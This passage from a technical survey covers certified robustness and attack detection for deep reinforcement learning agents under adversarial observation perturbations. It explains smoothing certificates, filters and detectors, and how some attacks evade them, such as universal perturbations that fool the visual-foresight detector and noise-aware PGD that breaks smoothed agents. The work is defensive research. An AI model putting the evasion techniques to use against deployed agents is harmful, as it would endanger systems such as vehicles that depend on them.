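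Comparisons between defenses also depend heavily on who trained the agents. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO had a clean return of 5,252 in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper but 2,531 here. Under the same kind of learned adversary, it scored 3,703 in Belaire and colleagues' test and 1,353 in this one.

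## Certificates carried over from image classifiers

The returns under attack reported so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate doesn't depend on that choice, because it is a proof that an action stays the same, or that the return stays above a stated value, under every attack within a budget. Researchers first developed certificates for image classifiers, and the kind that works on the largest classifiers relies on random noise.

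### Randomized smoothing for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a recently proposed technique, randomized smoothing, and proved a tight guarantee for it. The program makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. Its answer is the class that wins the most votes. If the winner has a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up has $p_B$, no attack smaller than

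$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the winner. $R$ is called the certified radius. It limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32.

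The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centered on the true image and one on the altered image. If the attack is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot differ much. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, identifies the classifier that the shift would hurt most, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that classifier, a class with a vote share of $p$ keeps a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ after an attack of size $r$. For example, a share of 90% falls to no less than 61% if $r = \sigma$. The calculation needs only the votes from the network, so it works for a network of any size. Because the program estimates the shares from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

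On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the images against attacks with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.5. An attack at that limit could change one color value by half its range, or change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image by only a third of a grey level each.

### Why the proof does not carry over to an episode

The proof still works for a single decision by an agent, because the attacker has to choose the perturbation before the program draws the noise. Over an episode, however, the attacker can learn from earlier decisions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) illustrate this with a two-step episode in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The agent acts on a noisy first observation, and the attacker can use what that action reveals about the noise to choose the second perturbation. In Pong, if the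 noise has already sent the paddle the wrong way, the attacker might use the rest of the budget to keep it there, and otherwise wait for a better moment.

How far the attack shifts the second observation then depends on the noise in the first, so the two noisy observations together no longer follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not apply because it compares two distributions of identical shape. Kumar and colleagues call such an attacker "adaptive", but "reactive" avoids confusion with attacks designed against a known defense.

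A defender could certify each action separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for some of their agents. If no action can change, neither can the return. But certifying 99% of the actions in a 1,000-step episode leaves ten uncertified, and after the first of those the agent may enter states that nobody has checked.

### CARRL and the best guaranteed value

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a different tool from image classification, the layer-by-layer limits that SA-DQN and RADIAL use in training. Their method, CARRL, needs no noise and no retraining. It computes the limits while a finished DQN agent is acting. For each action, it finds a value $\underline{Q}$ that the Q-value cannot fall below if the true state is within the budget of the observation, and it takes the action with the highest such value:

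$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a \underline{Q}(s_{\text{obs}}, a), \qquad \underline{Q}(s_{\text{obs}}, a) \le \min_{s \in B(s_{\text{obs}})} Q(s, a)$$

Suppose a car's Q-value is 10 for driving on and 8 for braking. If driving on could be worth as little as 3 because of a small observation error, but braking is worth at least 6, CARRL brakes. These lower bounds may be looser than necessary, but this doesn't change CARRL's choice if they rank the actions in the same order as exact bounds would, as Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

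In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 200. Random noise of size 0.25 cut an ordinary DQN agent's return from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. CARRL used a budget of only 0.05, so the limits did not cover much of the noise, and the 180 is a test result, not a certified return. CARRL also reduced collisions in a task where the agent has to avoid other moving objects.

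The certificate limits how far the Q-value of the chosen action can fall below that of the best action in the true state, which is a narrower guarantee than one on return. Kumar and colleagues object that these Q-values are the network's own estimates, which may be wrong. They also come from ordinary training, so they do not account for attacks later in the episode. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few input numbers, and Lütjens and colleagues left continuous actions to future work.

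### CROP and the radius of a single action

Wu and colleagues returned to randomized smoothing. Their agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average, $\tilde{Q}$. A classifier's vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, but Q-values can have any range, so the radius formula first rescales them:

$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}(s_t,a_1) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}(s_t,a_2) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right)\right)$$

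Here $a_1$ is the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the network can output. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.5, the radius is

$$r_t = 0.05 \times (0.842 - 0) \approx 0.042$$

No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.042 can change this action, but that radius is small for an image. The attacks on Atari agents in the earlier comparisons changed every pixel by up to one grey level. On a single 84-by-84 frame, the $\ell_2$ norm of such a change can reach $84/255 \approx 0.33$, about eight times the radius. More noise would increase the radius if the gap between the two values stayed the same, but it also narrows the gap by blurring the difference between the actions.

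The radius also depends heavily on the range of the Q-values, which Wu and colleagues estimate from a sample of states. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give an example with average Q-values of 3 and −3, noise of 0.1 and 100 noisy copies. The radius is 0.007 if the range runs from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if it runs from −3.5 to 3.5. They warn that an estimated range narrower than the true one could make an agent look much more robust than it is. However, CROP clips Q-values to the estimated range before averaging, so the proof should still hold for an agent that acts on the clipped values, though that agent may play worse.

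The small number of copies also lowers the radius, because the formula allows for sampling error. With 10,000 copies instead of 100, the radius for the wider range would be about 0.035, but running the network 10,000 times for every decision would be far too slow for most agents.

Wu and colleagues computed radii for nine kinds of DQN agent. On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest radius at every noise level, up to $\sigma = 1$. On Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation did best, and most agents tolerated only noise of about 0.01 to 0.03. The radii in Pong rose and fell in a regular cycle with the ball's movement, so an attacker who knew the cycle could wait until the radius was small.

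### CROP's bounds on return

CROP turns its guarantees about individual actions into a lower bound on return by searching every sequence of actions an attacker could make the agent take. For a given attack budget, the radii determine which actions are possible at each step. The bound is the lowest return the search finds. It also holds against a reactive attacker, because the search covers every possible sequence.

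The search works only if the environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It can also become very large. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible episodes. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by discarding branches that cannot affect the answer and reusing earlier results.

Their other approach adds noise to every observation in an episode and treats the return as a single output. If the attacker can change each of $H$ observations by $\epsilon$, the whole sequence of changes has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. A bound on the average return subtracts

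$$(J_{\max} - J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}$$

from the average without an attacker, where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. For a game that the agent either wins or loses, with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, this subtracts 0.80. An agent that wins 95% of its games would be certain to win only 15%.

A tighter bound uses percentiles. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile without an attacker, where

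$$p' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\big)$$

For the median, with the same noise and budget, $p'$ falls quickly as episodes get longer:

| Steps in the episode | Percentile without an attacker that bounds the attacked median |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 2.3% |
| 900 | 0.13% |
| 2,500 | 0.00003% |

At 2,500 steps, the bound is the return that all but about one in 3.5 million noisy episodes exceed. Estimating this bound would take many millions of episodes, and the bound would probably be very low.

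Wu and colleagues compared their bounds with the returns of the same agents under PGD attacks. The percentile bound was much closer to those returns than the bound on the average was, and the bound from the search matched them over a wide range of budgets. In Pong, though, the search gave a bound above zero only with little noise and over a narrow range of budgets. Some agents with the same return under attack had very different certified returns, so a good test result is a poor guide to what can be proved about an agent.

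### Policy smoothing and reactive attackers

CROP's proofs for noisy episodes treat the perturbations as a fixed list, which leaves out an attacker who reacts to the noise. Kumar and colleagues closed this gap. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and lets the policy act on it. It draws the noise only once per step, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of a decision. The attacker has a single budget $B$ for the whole episode:

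$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. The attacker can divide this budget freely, for example by saving it for the moments when the ball is near the paddle. Kumar and colleagues prove that if a smoothed agent achieves some result with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it achieves the same result under any such attack with probability at least

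$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

Apart from the total budget, this is the same formula as for a classifier. The difficult part is showing that reacting does not help the attacker in the worst case. The proof has three steps:

1. An attacker who makes random choices does no better than one who doesn't. Some sequence of those choices does at least as much damage as the average, so the attacker could simply use that sequence every time.
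2. Take the last two steps at which the attacker changes anything, and hold everything before them fixed. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so only the combined size of the two changes matters. The attacker might as well make a single change of that size at the earlier step.
3. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first number of the first observation. Only one shift of a Gaussian cloud remains, and the ordinary Neyman-Pearson lemma covers it.

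The proof covers the worst combination of game and policy, in which the outcome depends only on the first observation. It does not imply that attackers should use their whole budget on the first frame of Pong. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the attacked probability exactly equals the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the game. The theorem also extends CROP's percentile bound to reactive attackers, because CROP's per-step budgets combine to at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$.

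For a game that ends in a win or a loss, the formula gives these certified win rates:

| Win rate with noise, no attacker | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 80% | 44% | 12% | 2% |

If the return can take many values, the program applies the formula to the chance of exceeding each value and adds up the results. In CartPole, an agent with at least a 99% chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps has a clean return of at least 198 and a certified return of at least 181 when $B = \sigma$.

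Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 noisy episodes of each task without an attacker to estimate these chances, and reported bounds that hold with 95% confidence:

| Task | New observation at each step | Length of an episode | Certified return above an undefended agent's attacked return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 numbers | Up to 200 steps | Yes |
| Pong, one point | 84-by-84 image | About 100 steps | Yes |
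| Freeway | 84-by-84 image | 250 steps | Not claimed |
| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | Up to 999 steps | Not claimed |
| Pong, full game | 84-by-84 image | First to 21 points | No |

The last column is a demanding test of the smoothed agent because it compares the worst that any attacker could do to that agent with what one particular attack did to an ordinary agent. But the budgets are small compared with those in other work. An attack that changes every pixel by one grey level in each of 100 frames has a total $\ell_2$ norm of about 3.3. To guarantee even the 74% in the table against this attack, the agent would have to win 95% of its points with noise of $\sigma = 3.3$, which is more than three times the range from black to white.

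The guarantee weakens over longer episodes, such as a full game of Pong. The formula allows for one perturbation ruining every later reward, but in Pong each point is almost a fresh start, so a perturbation usually affects only one. An attacker who needs a budget of $b$ to disrupt one point needs $b\sqrt{n}$ to disrupt $n$ of them, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. With $b = \sigma/2$, an agent with a 95% chance of winning a single point keeps at least an 87% chance under attack. Over 25 points, the budget grows to $2.5\sigma$, and the guarantee for any outcome that had a 95% chance before the attack falls to 20%. A better certificate would have to take into account that the points are nearly independent, which policy smoothing by design does not do.

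Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents and found them much more robust than the certificates guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack too weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on a single draw of noise that the attacker cannot predict.

### The return lost to noise

An agent that never saw noise in training may play badly once someone adds it. Sun, Gao and Weng measured the loss on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. They also tested a repair, S-DQN, which places a second network, called a denoiser, in front of the trained Q-network. The table gives clean return, then return under the learned attack from PA-ATLA at a budget of 0.05 per pixel. All scores are averages on a scale where ordinary DQN's clean return is 1:

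| Agent | Without noise | Noise added after training | Noise and a denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.44 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| SA-DQN | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.23 | not tested |
| WocaR-RL | 0.87 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.21 | not tested |

Noise alone reduced these agents' clean return by 58% to 71% and barely protected them. This criticism applies more to CROP, which adds noise to agents that are already trained, than to policy smoothing. Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise, so the middle column is weak evidence of how those agents would have scored.

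S-DQN trains the denoiser on two losses and leaves the Q-network unchanged. One loss is the difference between the denoiser's output and the original frame without noise, and the other is the usual DQN error, computed on the denoised frame. S-DQN also replaces CROP's averages with votes. For each noisy copy, the action with the highest Q-value gets one vote. The vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the radius formula for classifiers applies without any estimate of the Q-values' range. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.13.

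PPO agents tolerate noise better. Adding noise after training lowered ordinary PPO's clean score on Hopper and Walker2d from 0.87 to 0.78 but raised ATLA's slightly. Sun, Gao and Weng therefore trained PPO agents directly with noise, using the median of the policy's outputs over many noisy copies of its input. With SA-PPO's penalty as well, the lowest score under four attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.60.

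Even a tiny change in the observation can slightly change a continuous action, so the action has no certified radius. Sun, Gao and Weng instead prove that the action stays within a range. If the attack is half the size of $\sigma$, for example, each joint's command stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the commands the policy gives under noise. This range can be wide, and even a narrow one does not guarantee a high return.

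They also found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of smoothed agents. PGD normally computes its gradient on the frame without noise, although the agent acts on noisy frames. Adding noise before computing the gradient made the attack much stronger. At a budget of 0.05 per pixel, S-DQN's return in Freeway was 32.0 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the new version. In RoadRunner, its return was 47,480 without an attack, 17,740 under ordinary PGD and 0 under the new version. These results are consistent with the certificates, because a change of 0.05 to every pixel of a frame has an $\ell_2$ norm of 4.2, far above the certified radius of any action. But they show that an agent with valid certificates can still score 0 under a larger attack.

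### Bounds for risk-sensitive objectives

A bound on the average return may not be enough where a rare disaster matters more than a good average. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a different quantity:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

Here $R$ is the return, and a more negative $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. An agent that always earns 10 scores 10. An agent that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average, but with $\beta = -0.2$ it scores only 3.4.

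The method extends ReCePS, a 2024 certificate by Mu and colleagues. An attacker changes how likely each possible episode is, and working out all the ways of doing this is too hard. The program therefore considers a larger but simpler set, which contains every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. Finding the worst member of that set is a convex problem with only two unknowns, which a computer can solve using sampled episodes. For a budget $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the distance is a total variation of

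$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

At $\epsilon = \sigma$ this is 0.38, so the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most 38 percentage points.

The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang argue that this is enough because an early error affects everything that follows. The assumption may be harmless, since Kumar and colleagues proved that an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget does the most damage by spending it all on the first step, and an $\ell_1$ budget never allows more than an $\ell_2$ budget of the same size. But Li, Panda and Xiang do not prove this for their own objective.

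The team tested agents on CartPole, Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft), and a problem in which the agent decides when to repair a machine. Agents trained with a risk-averse objective usually had higher certified bounds than agents trained for the average return, even when the bound was on the average return. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

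The repair problem suggests why. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10, a repair costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear reaches a threshold, and a risk-averse agent sets the threshold lower. If the true wear is 7 and the observation is off by 1, an agent with a threshold of 5 still repairs the machine, but an agent with a threshold of 7 might wait and let it break down. However, an agent that is too cautious pays for repairs it doesn't need.

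The advantage of risk-averse training was greatest at large budgets, where the certificates are weakest. In Lunar Lander the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1. If that noise is also the $\sigma$ in the formula, the total variation at a budget of 0.5 is above 0.999999, so the proof rules out almost nothing. The bound then depends mainly on the worst returns in the sample, which risk-averse training improves.

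### Horizons, agents and attacks without certificates

Long episodes remain the main obstacle. For noise-based bounds on return to keep the same guarantee, the attacker's per-step budget must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the episode length, so an episode 100 times as long allows a budget only a tenth as large. Policy smoothing gave no useful certificate for a full game of Pong. CROP's search avoids this scaling but needs a deterministic environment and a manageable number of branches. None of these methods gives a useful guarantee for an agent that runs continuously, such as a car on a long journey, unless the attacker is very weak.

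The size of the network matters less for smoothing than for CARRL, whose limits become looser as they pass through more layers. A larger network can use the same smoothing formula if it performs well under noise. But the evidence comes from small agents. Kumar and colleagues used networks with three convolutional layers for Atari, and Sun, Gao and Weng tested robots whose observations consist of 11 and 17 numbers. Smoothing has certified classifiers on ImageNet, but none of these agents acts on full-size color images.

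Most of the certificates cover only perturbations with a small $\ell_2$ norm because, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, ordinary Gaussian noise protects equally in every direction. The same overview describes other noise shapes for classifiers, and ReCePS extends certificates for agents to the $\ell_1$ norm and to limits on how many input values an attacker changes. These methods still have to convert a limit on each pixel, the usual budget in Atari tests, into an $\ell_2$ limit, which is 84 times as large for a single frame.

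The proofs also assume limits on where the attacker can interfere. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can alter each frame once, when it arrives, but cannot later alter the agent's memory of it. None of the certificates covers poisoned training data, tampering with the agent's motors, a physical change to the environment such as an obstacle on the road, or an opponent who plays unusual but legal moves. Such an opponent leaves every observation accurate but changes the game itself, which the proofs treat as fixed.

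## Filtering and detecting attacked observations

A defender can also leave a trained policy unchanged and put a program between it and the sensors. A filter changes every observation to try to remove any perturbation. A detector looks for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, raises an alarm or substitutes another observation. Most of these programs don't require retraining the agent, so they are easy to add to a finished one. Randomized smoothing also belongs to this group but, unlike the others, comes with proofs of robustness.

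### Filters on two control tasks

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such defenses on two tasks whose observations are short lists of numbers. LunarLander has eight, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. Highway, a simulated driving task, has 25. They trained a DQN, a PPO and a SAC agent for each task, then combined each of the six agents with four attack conditions (no attack, FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential numbers) and eight defense conditions, including no defense. Each of the 192 combinations ran for 600 episodes at budgets from 0 to 0.05.

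The defenses are simple. Temporal smoothing replaces each observation with the average of the last three, and median smoothing takes the median of the last five. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each value. Feature squeezing rounds each value to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping pulls back values far from the usual range. The detector compares each observation with recent ones and replaces any suspicious observation with the last one it accepted.

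The score is roughly the agent's average return over all the budgets, divided by its clean return. A score of 1 means the agent lost no return on average. The score can fall below zero because LunarLander gives negative rewards for crashing. For an agent with a clean return of 250, a score of −2.018 means an average return of about −505.

| Defense | LunarLander, DQN under FGSM | LunarLander, SAC under PGD | Highway, DQN under FGSM | Highway, SAC under PGD |
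|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.590 | 0.969 | 1.004 |
| Temporal smoothing | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.530 |
| Median smoothing | 0.794 | 0.656 | 0.953 | 0.546 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.728 | 0.556 | 0.965 | 1.003 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.547 | 0.346 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.453 | −0.846 | 0.983 | 0.302 |
| Detector | −2.018 | −0.634 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

For the DQN lander, feature squeezing, outlier clipping and the detector each reduced return more than the attacks did. For the SAC lander under PGD, only outlier clipping and the detector reduced return more than the attack did, although feature squeezing also lowered the score.

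Feature squeezing comes from image classification, where rounding pixel values reduces accuracy little. Rounding to 16 shades leaves neighboring shades 17 of the original grey levels apart. An Atari screen is mostly flat areas in a few shades, so rounding removes a change of one grey level across a whole area unless the area's shade is near a rounding boundary. The ball and paddle remain visible because each covers several pixels that contrast with the background.

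The lander's tilt is a single number, and small differences in it matter. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are 0.133 apart, and rounding can change a value by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack in the benchmark does. None of these levels is zero, so an upright lander would always appear to lean slightly, and the agent would correct a tilt that isn't there. Mohan and colleagues also suspect that feature squeezing suits images better, but their benchmark has no image tasks to test this.

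The detector's scores for the DQN lander were −2.018 under FGSM, −2.019 under PGD and −2.027 under JSMA. The detector itself is probably causing the damage, since such different attacks would be unlikely to produce such similar scores. Unlike a classifier, an agent has to keep acting after a false alarm. If the lander speeds up sharply and the detector mistakes this for an attack, the agent receives an old observation and responds to an outdated height and speed. Meanwhile, the true state moves further from the last accepted one, so the next true observation looks even more suspicious, and one false alarm can lead to a long series of them.

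Outlier clipping can fail in a similar way. It judges a value's deviation relative to its typical recent variation. A signal that has stayed constant, such as one indicating whether a leg is touching the ground, has no recent variation, so even a genuine change counts as an outlier.

### Temporal smoothing and the limits of the benchmark

*RoAd-RL* states in its abstract that temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance", but its results only partly support this. For SAC on LunarLander, smoothing recovered about 40% of the return lost to PGD. For SAC on Highway, where the attacks did no damage, it cut the score by almost half. Of the 18 combinations of agent and attack in the paper's table, smoothing raised the score in six, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in nine.

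One drawback of smoothing is delay. If a value changes steadily, the average of the last three observations equals the value one step ago. This delay may explain why smoothing hurt SAC but not DQN on Highway. SAC sets continuous controls, which have to respond quickly, while DQN picks from a short list of actions.

The attacks were also weaker than those a determined attacker would use. The program computes each perturbation from the policy alone, without accounting for the defense it applies afterwards. An attacker who knew about temporal smoothing could push every observation in the same direction. If three observations are each 0.05 too high, their average is also 0.05 too high, so smoothing would not reduce the error.

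PGD did less damage than FGSM to the DQN lander (0.848 against 0.793), although it normally does more. The team suggests that a single step is enough to cross the boundary between two actions. The PGD settings may also have contributed. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so the attack could change a number in the observation by the full budget only if every step went the same way. For SAC, the budget limited the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each number. A budget of 0.05 spread evenly over Highway's 25 numbers changes each by only 0.01, which could be why SAC seemed immune there.

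The three random seeds varied the test episodes, but each result comes from a single trained agent, so a difference as small as 0.793 against 0.805 could easily disappear with another agent. The PPO results provide little evidence about robustness. On LunarLander, the PPO agent's best average return in training was 122.5, against 273.4 for DQN, and attacks raised its score to between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the weak policy, which random disturbances sometimes improve. On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defense, including the detector. An agent that chose the same action whatever it observed would produce this result.

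The published table also leaves out the runs without an attack, which would have shown directly how much each defense reduces return in normal use.

### Averaging several filters

In an earlier paper, part of the same team combined filters. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, passed each attacked observation through three filters and gave the agent the average of their outputs. The first filter adds random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and reconstructs it, trained on 5,000 clean observations. The third, principal component analysis, keeps only the main patterns of variation in clean data. The team tested a DQN agent on Highway and on a simpler task, merging into traffic, with 100 episodes for each condition:

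| Condition | Highway: return / collision rate | Merge: return / collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 / 0.03 | 11.93 / 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defense | 5.87 / 0.50 | 2.90 / 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.57 / 0.25 | 7.85 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 / 0.24 | 7.83 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, principal components | 7.15 / 0.26 | 8.07 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of all three | 18.38 / 0.09 | 11.49 / 0.02 |

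On Highway, each filter alone halved the collision rate but barely raised the return, while averaging the three filters' outputs tripled the return. The team hypothesizes that the filters make different errors, which partly cancel out, but no experiment tests this. The hypothesis also doesn't fully explain the result, because the noise filter does not remove the perturbation. That filter alone should carry at least a third of the perturbation into the average, unless the other two happen to overcorrect.

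The results are also hard to reconcile with those of the later benchmark, *RoAd-RL*. FGSM removed 81% of the DQN agent's return on Highway in the earlier paper but only 3% in *RoAd-RL*. The earlier paper does not state its attack budget, so a larger budget may explain the difference. It tested only FGSM, again with an attacker that did not account for the filters. *RoAd-RL* did not test the combined filter.

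### Comparing each frame with a prediction

An agent receives observations in order and can record the actions it takes between them, so a defender can check whether each new observation follows from the earlier observations and actions. A detector examining a single photograph has little to compare it with.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used this idea for Atari games. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy then processes both the observed frame $x_t$ and the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$, and the program compares the resulting action probabilities:

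$$\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a \mid x_t)\big| > H$$

If the difference exceeds the threshold $H$, the program flags an attack, and the agent acts on the predicted frame. Because the program compares actions instead of pixels, it ignores prediction errors that don't affect the agent's choice. Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 90% on the predicted frame and 20% on the observed one, with "down" taking the rest. The difference is 1.4 out of a possible 2.

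The team trained the prediction network on a million frames per game. The team then attacked half the frames with FGSM or one of two stronger methods, at a budget of 0.003. In all five games, visual foresight detected attacks better than three detectors from image classification, including one based on feature squeezing. The paper shows this with curves of missed attacks against false alarms, but gives no detection rate at a chosen threshold. Acting on predicted frames also kept returns high when a large share of the frames were attacked, while taking random actions after an alarm did not.

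These attackers did not know about the defense. Lin and colleagues expected that an attacker who did would have trouble, because no known prediction network could be made to output a frame that fooled a different network. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found a simpler way through. They used universal perturbations, the precomputed patterns mentioned earlier, and added them to every frame. These are the returns of DQN agents at a budget of 0.01:

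| Attack | Pong, no defense | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defense | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM, new pattern each time | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Universal, separate patterns for the four stacked frames | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Universal, one pattern for all frames | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Universal, from averaged gradients | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

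Visual foresight recovered the whole return under FGSM but lost every point in Pong under one of the universal attacks, probably because the prediction network learns to copy the background from one frame to the next. If the same faint pattern covers every earlier frame, the network may copy it into the prediction, and the policy then makes the same mistake on the predicted frame as on the observed one. The return in Freeway without an attack also fell from 34 to 32, presumably because of false alarms.

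The method needs a task where the next frame is predictable. Lin and colleagues consider it suitable for games and controlled indoor robotics, but not yet for open roads, where the view changes too much.

### Monitoring the agent's actions

Tekgul and colleagues proposed a detector, AD³, that ignores the images and monitors only what the agent does. In a given game, a trained agent tends to follow one action with another at fairly stable rates, and an attack disturbs them. The detector works as follows:

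1. Before deployment, it records clean episodes and estimates how often each action follows each other action.
2. It runs more clean episodes and measures how far their rates differ from the recorded ones, using the KL divergence. A high percentile of these differences becomes the threshold.
3. During use, it updates the rates for the current episode at every step and raises an alarm if they differ from the recorded rates by more than the threshold allows.

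For example, if a clean agent repeats "up" 80% of the time but an attacked one repeats it only 50% of the time, the KL divergence for that action is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

Tekgul and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. Both were 100% in Pong for all five attacks and all three learning algorithms, and in Freeway for 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and algorithm. The detector did worse in Breakout, where attacked episodes often ended before it had recorded enough actions. The team tuned the settings for each agent to get the best combination of precision and recall, so the scores may be higher than they would be against a new attack.

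The detector is also slow. With the best settings for one DQN agent, it ignored the first 400 steps and then used windows of 200 steps. An alarm after several hundred steps still helps in Pong, where the agent can suspend the game before it loses, but a self-driving car could have crashed by then.

Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by perturbing fewer frames, but argue that this would also make the attack less effective. The timed attack on Atari agents described earlier is evidence against this, since altering about 25% of the frames did as much damage as altering all of them. The team tested AD³ only on attacks that continue throughout an episode, so it is unknown whether AD³ would detect the timed attack.

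### Rebuilding the observation with a diffusion model

Instead of only comparing the observation with a prediction, a defender can try to reconstruct the true state from it. Recent methods do this with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training adds Gaussian noise to clean data in small steps:

$$x_i = \sqrt{1-\beta_i}\, x_{i-1} + \sqrt{\beta_i}\, z$$

Here $z$ is fresh noise and $\beta_i$ sets how much of it step $i$ adds. The network learns to predict the noise, so it can remove the noise step by step.

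*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) trains such a model on observations from clean episodes. When the agent receives an observation, the program adds a little noise to each pixel and runs a few denoising steps, repeating this several times to produce a set of possible true states. Ordinary perturbations create images that the game could never produce. Because the model was trained only on real game screens, it tends to turn a slightly altered screen back into a real one. The agent also uses the model during its own training, so this defense is not purely an add-on to a trained agent.

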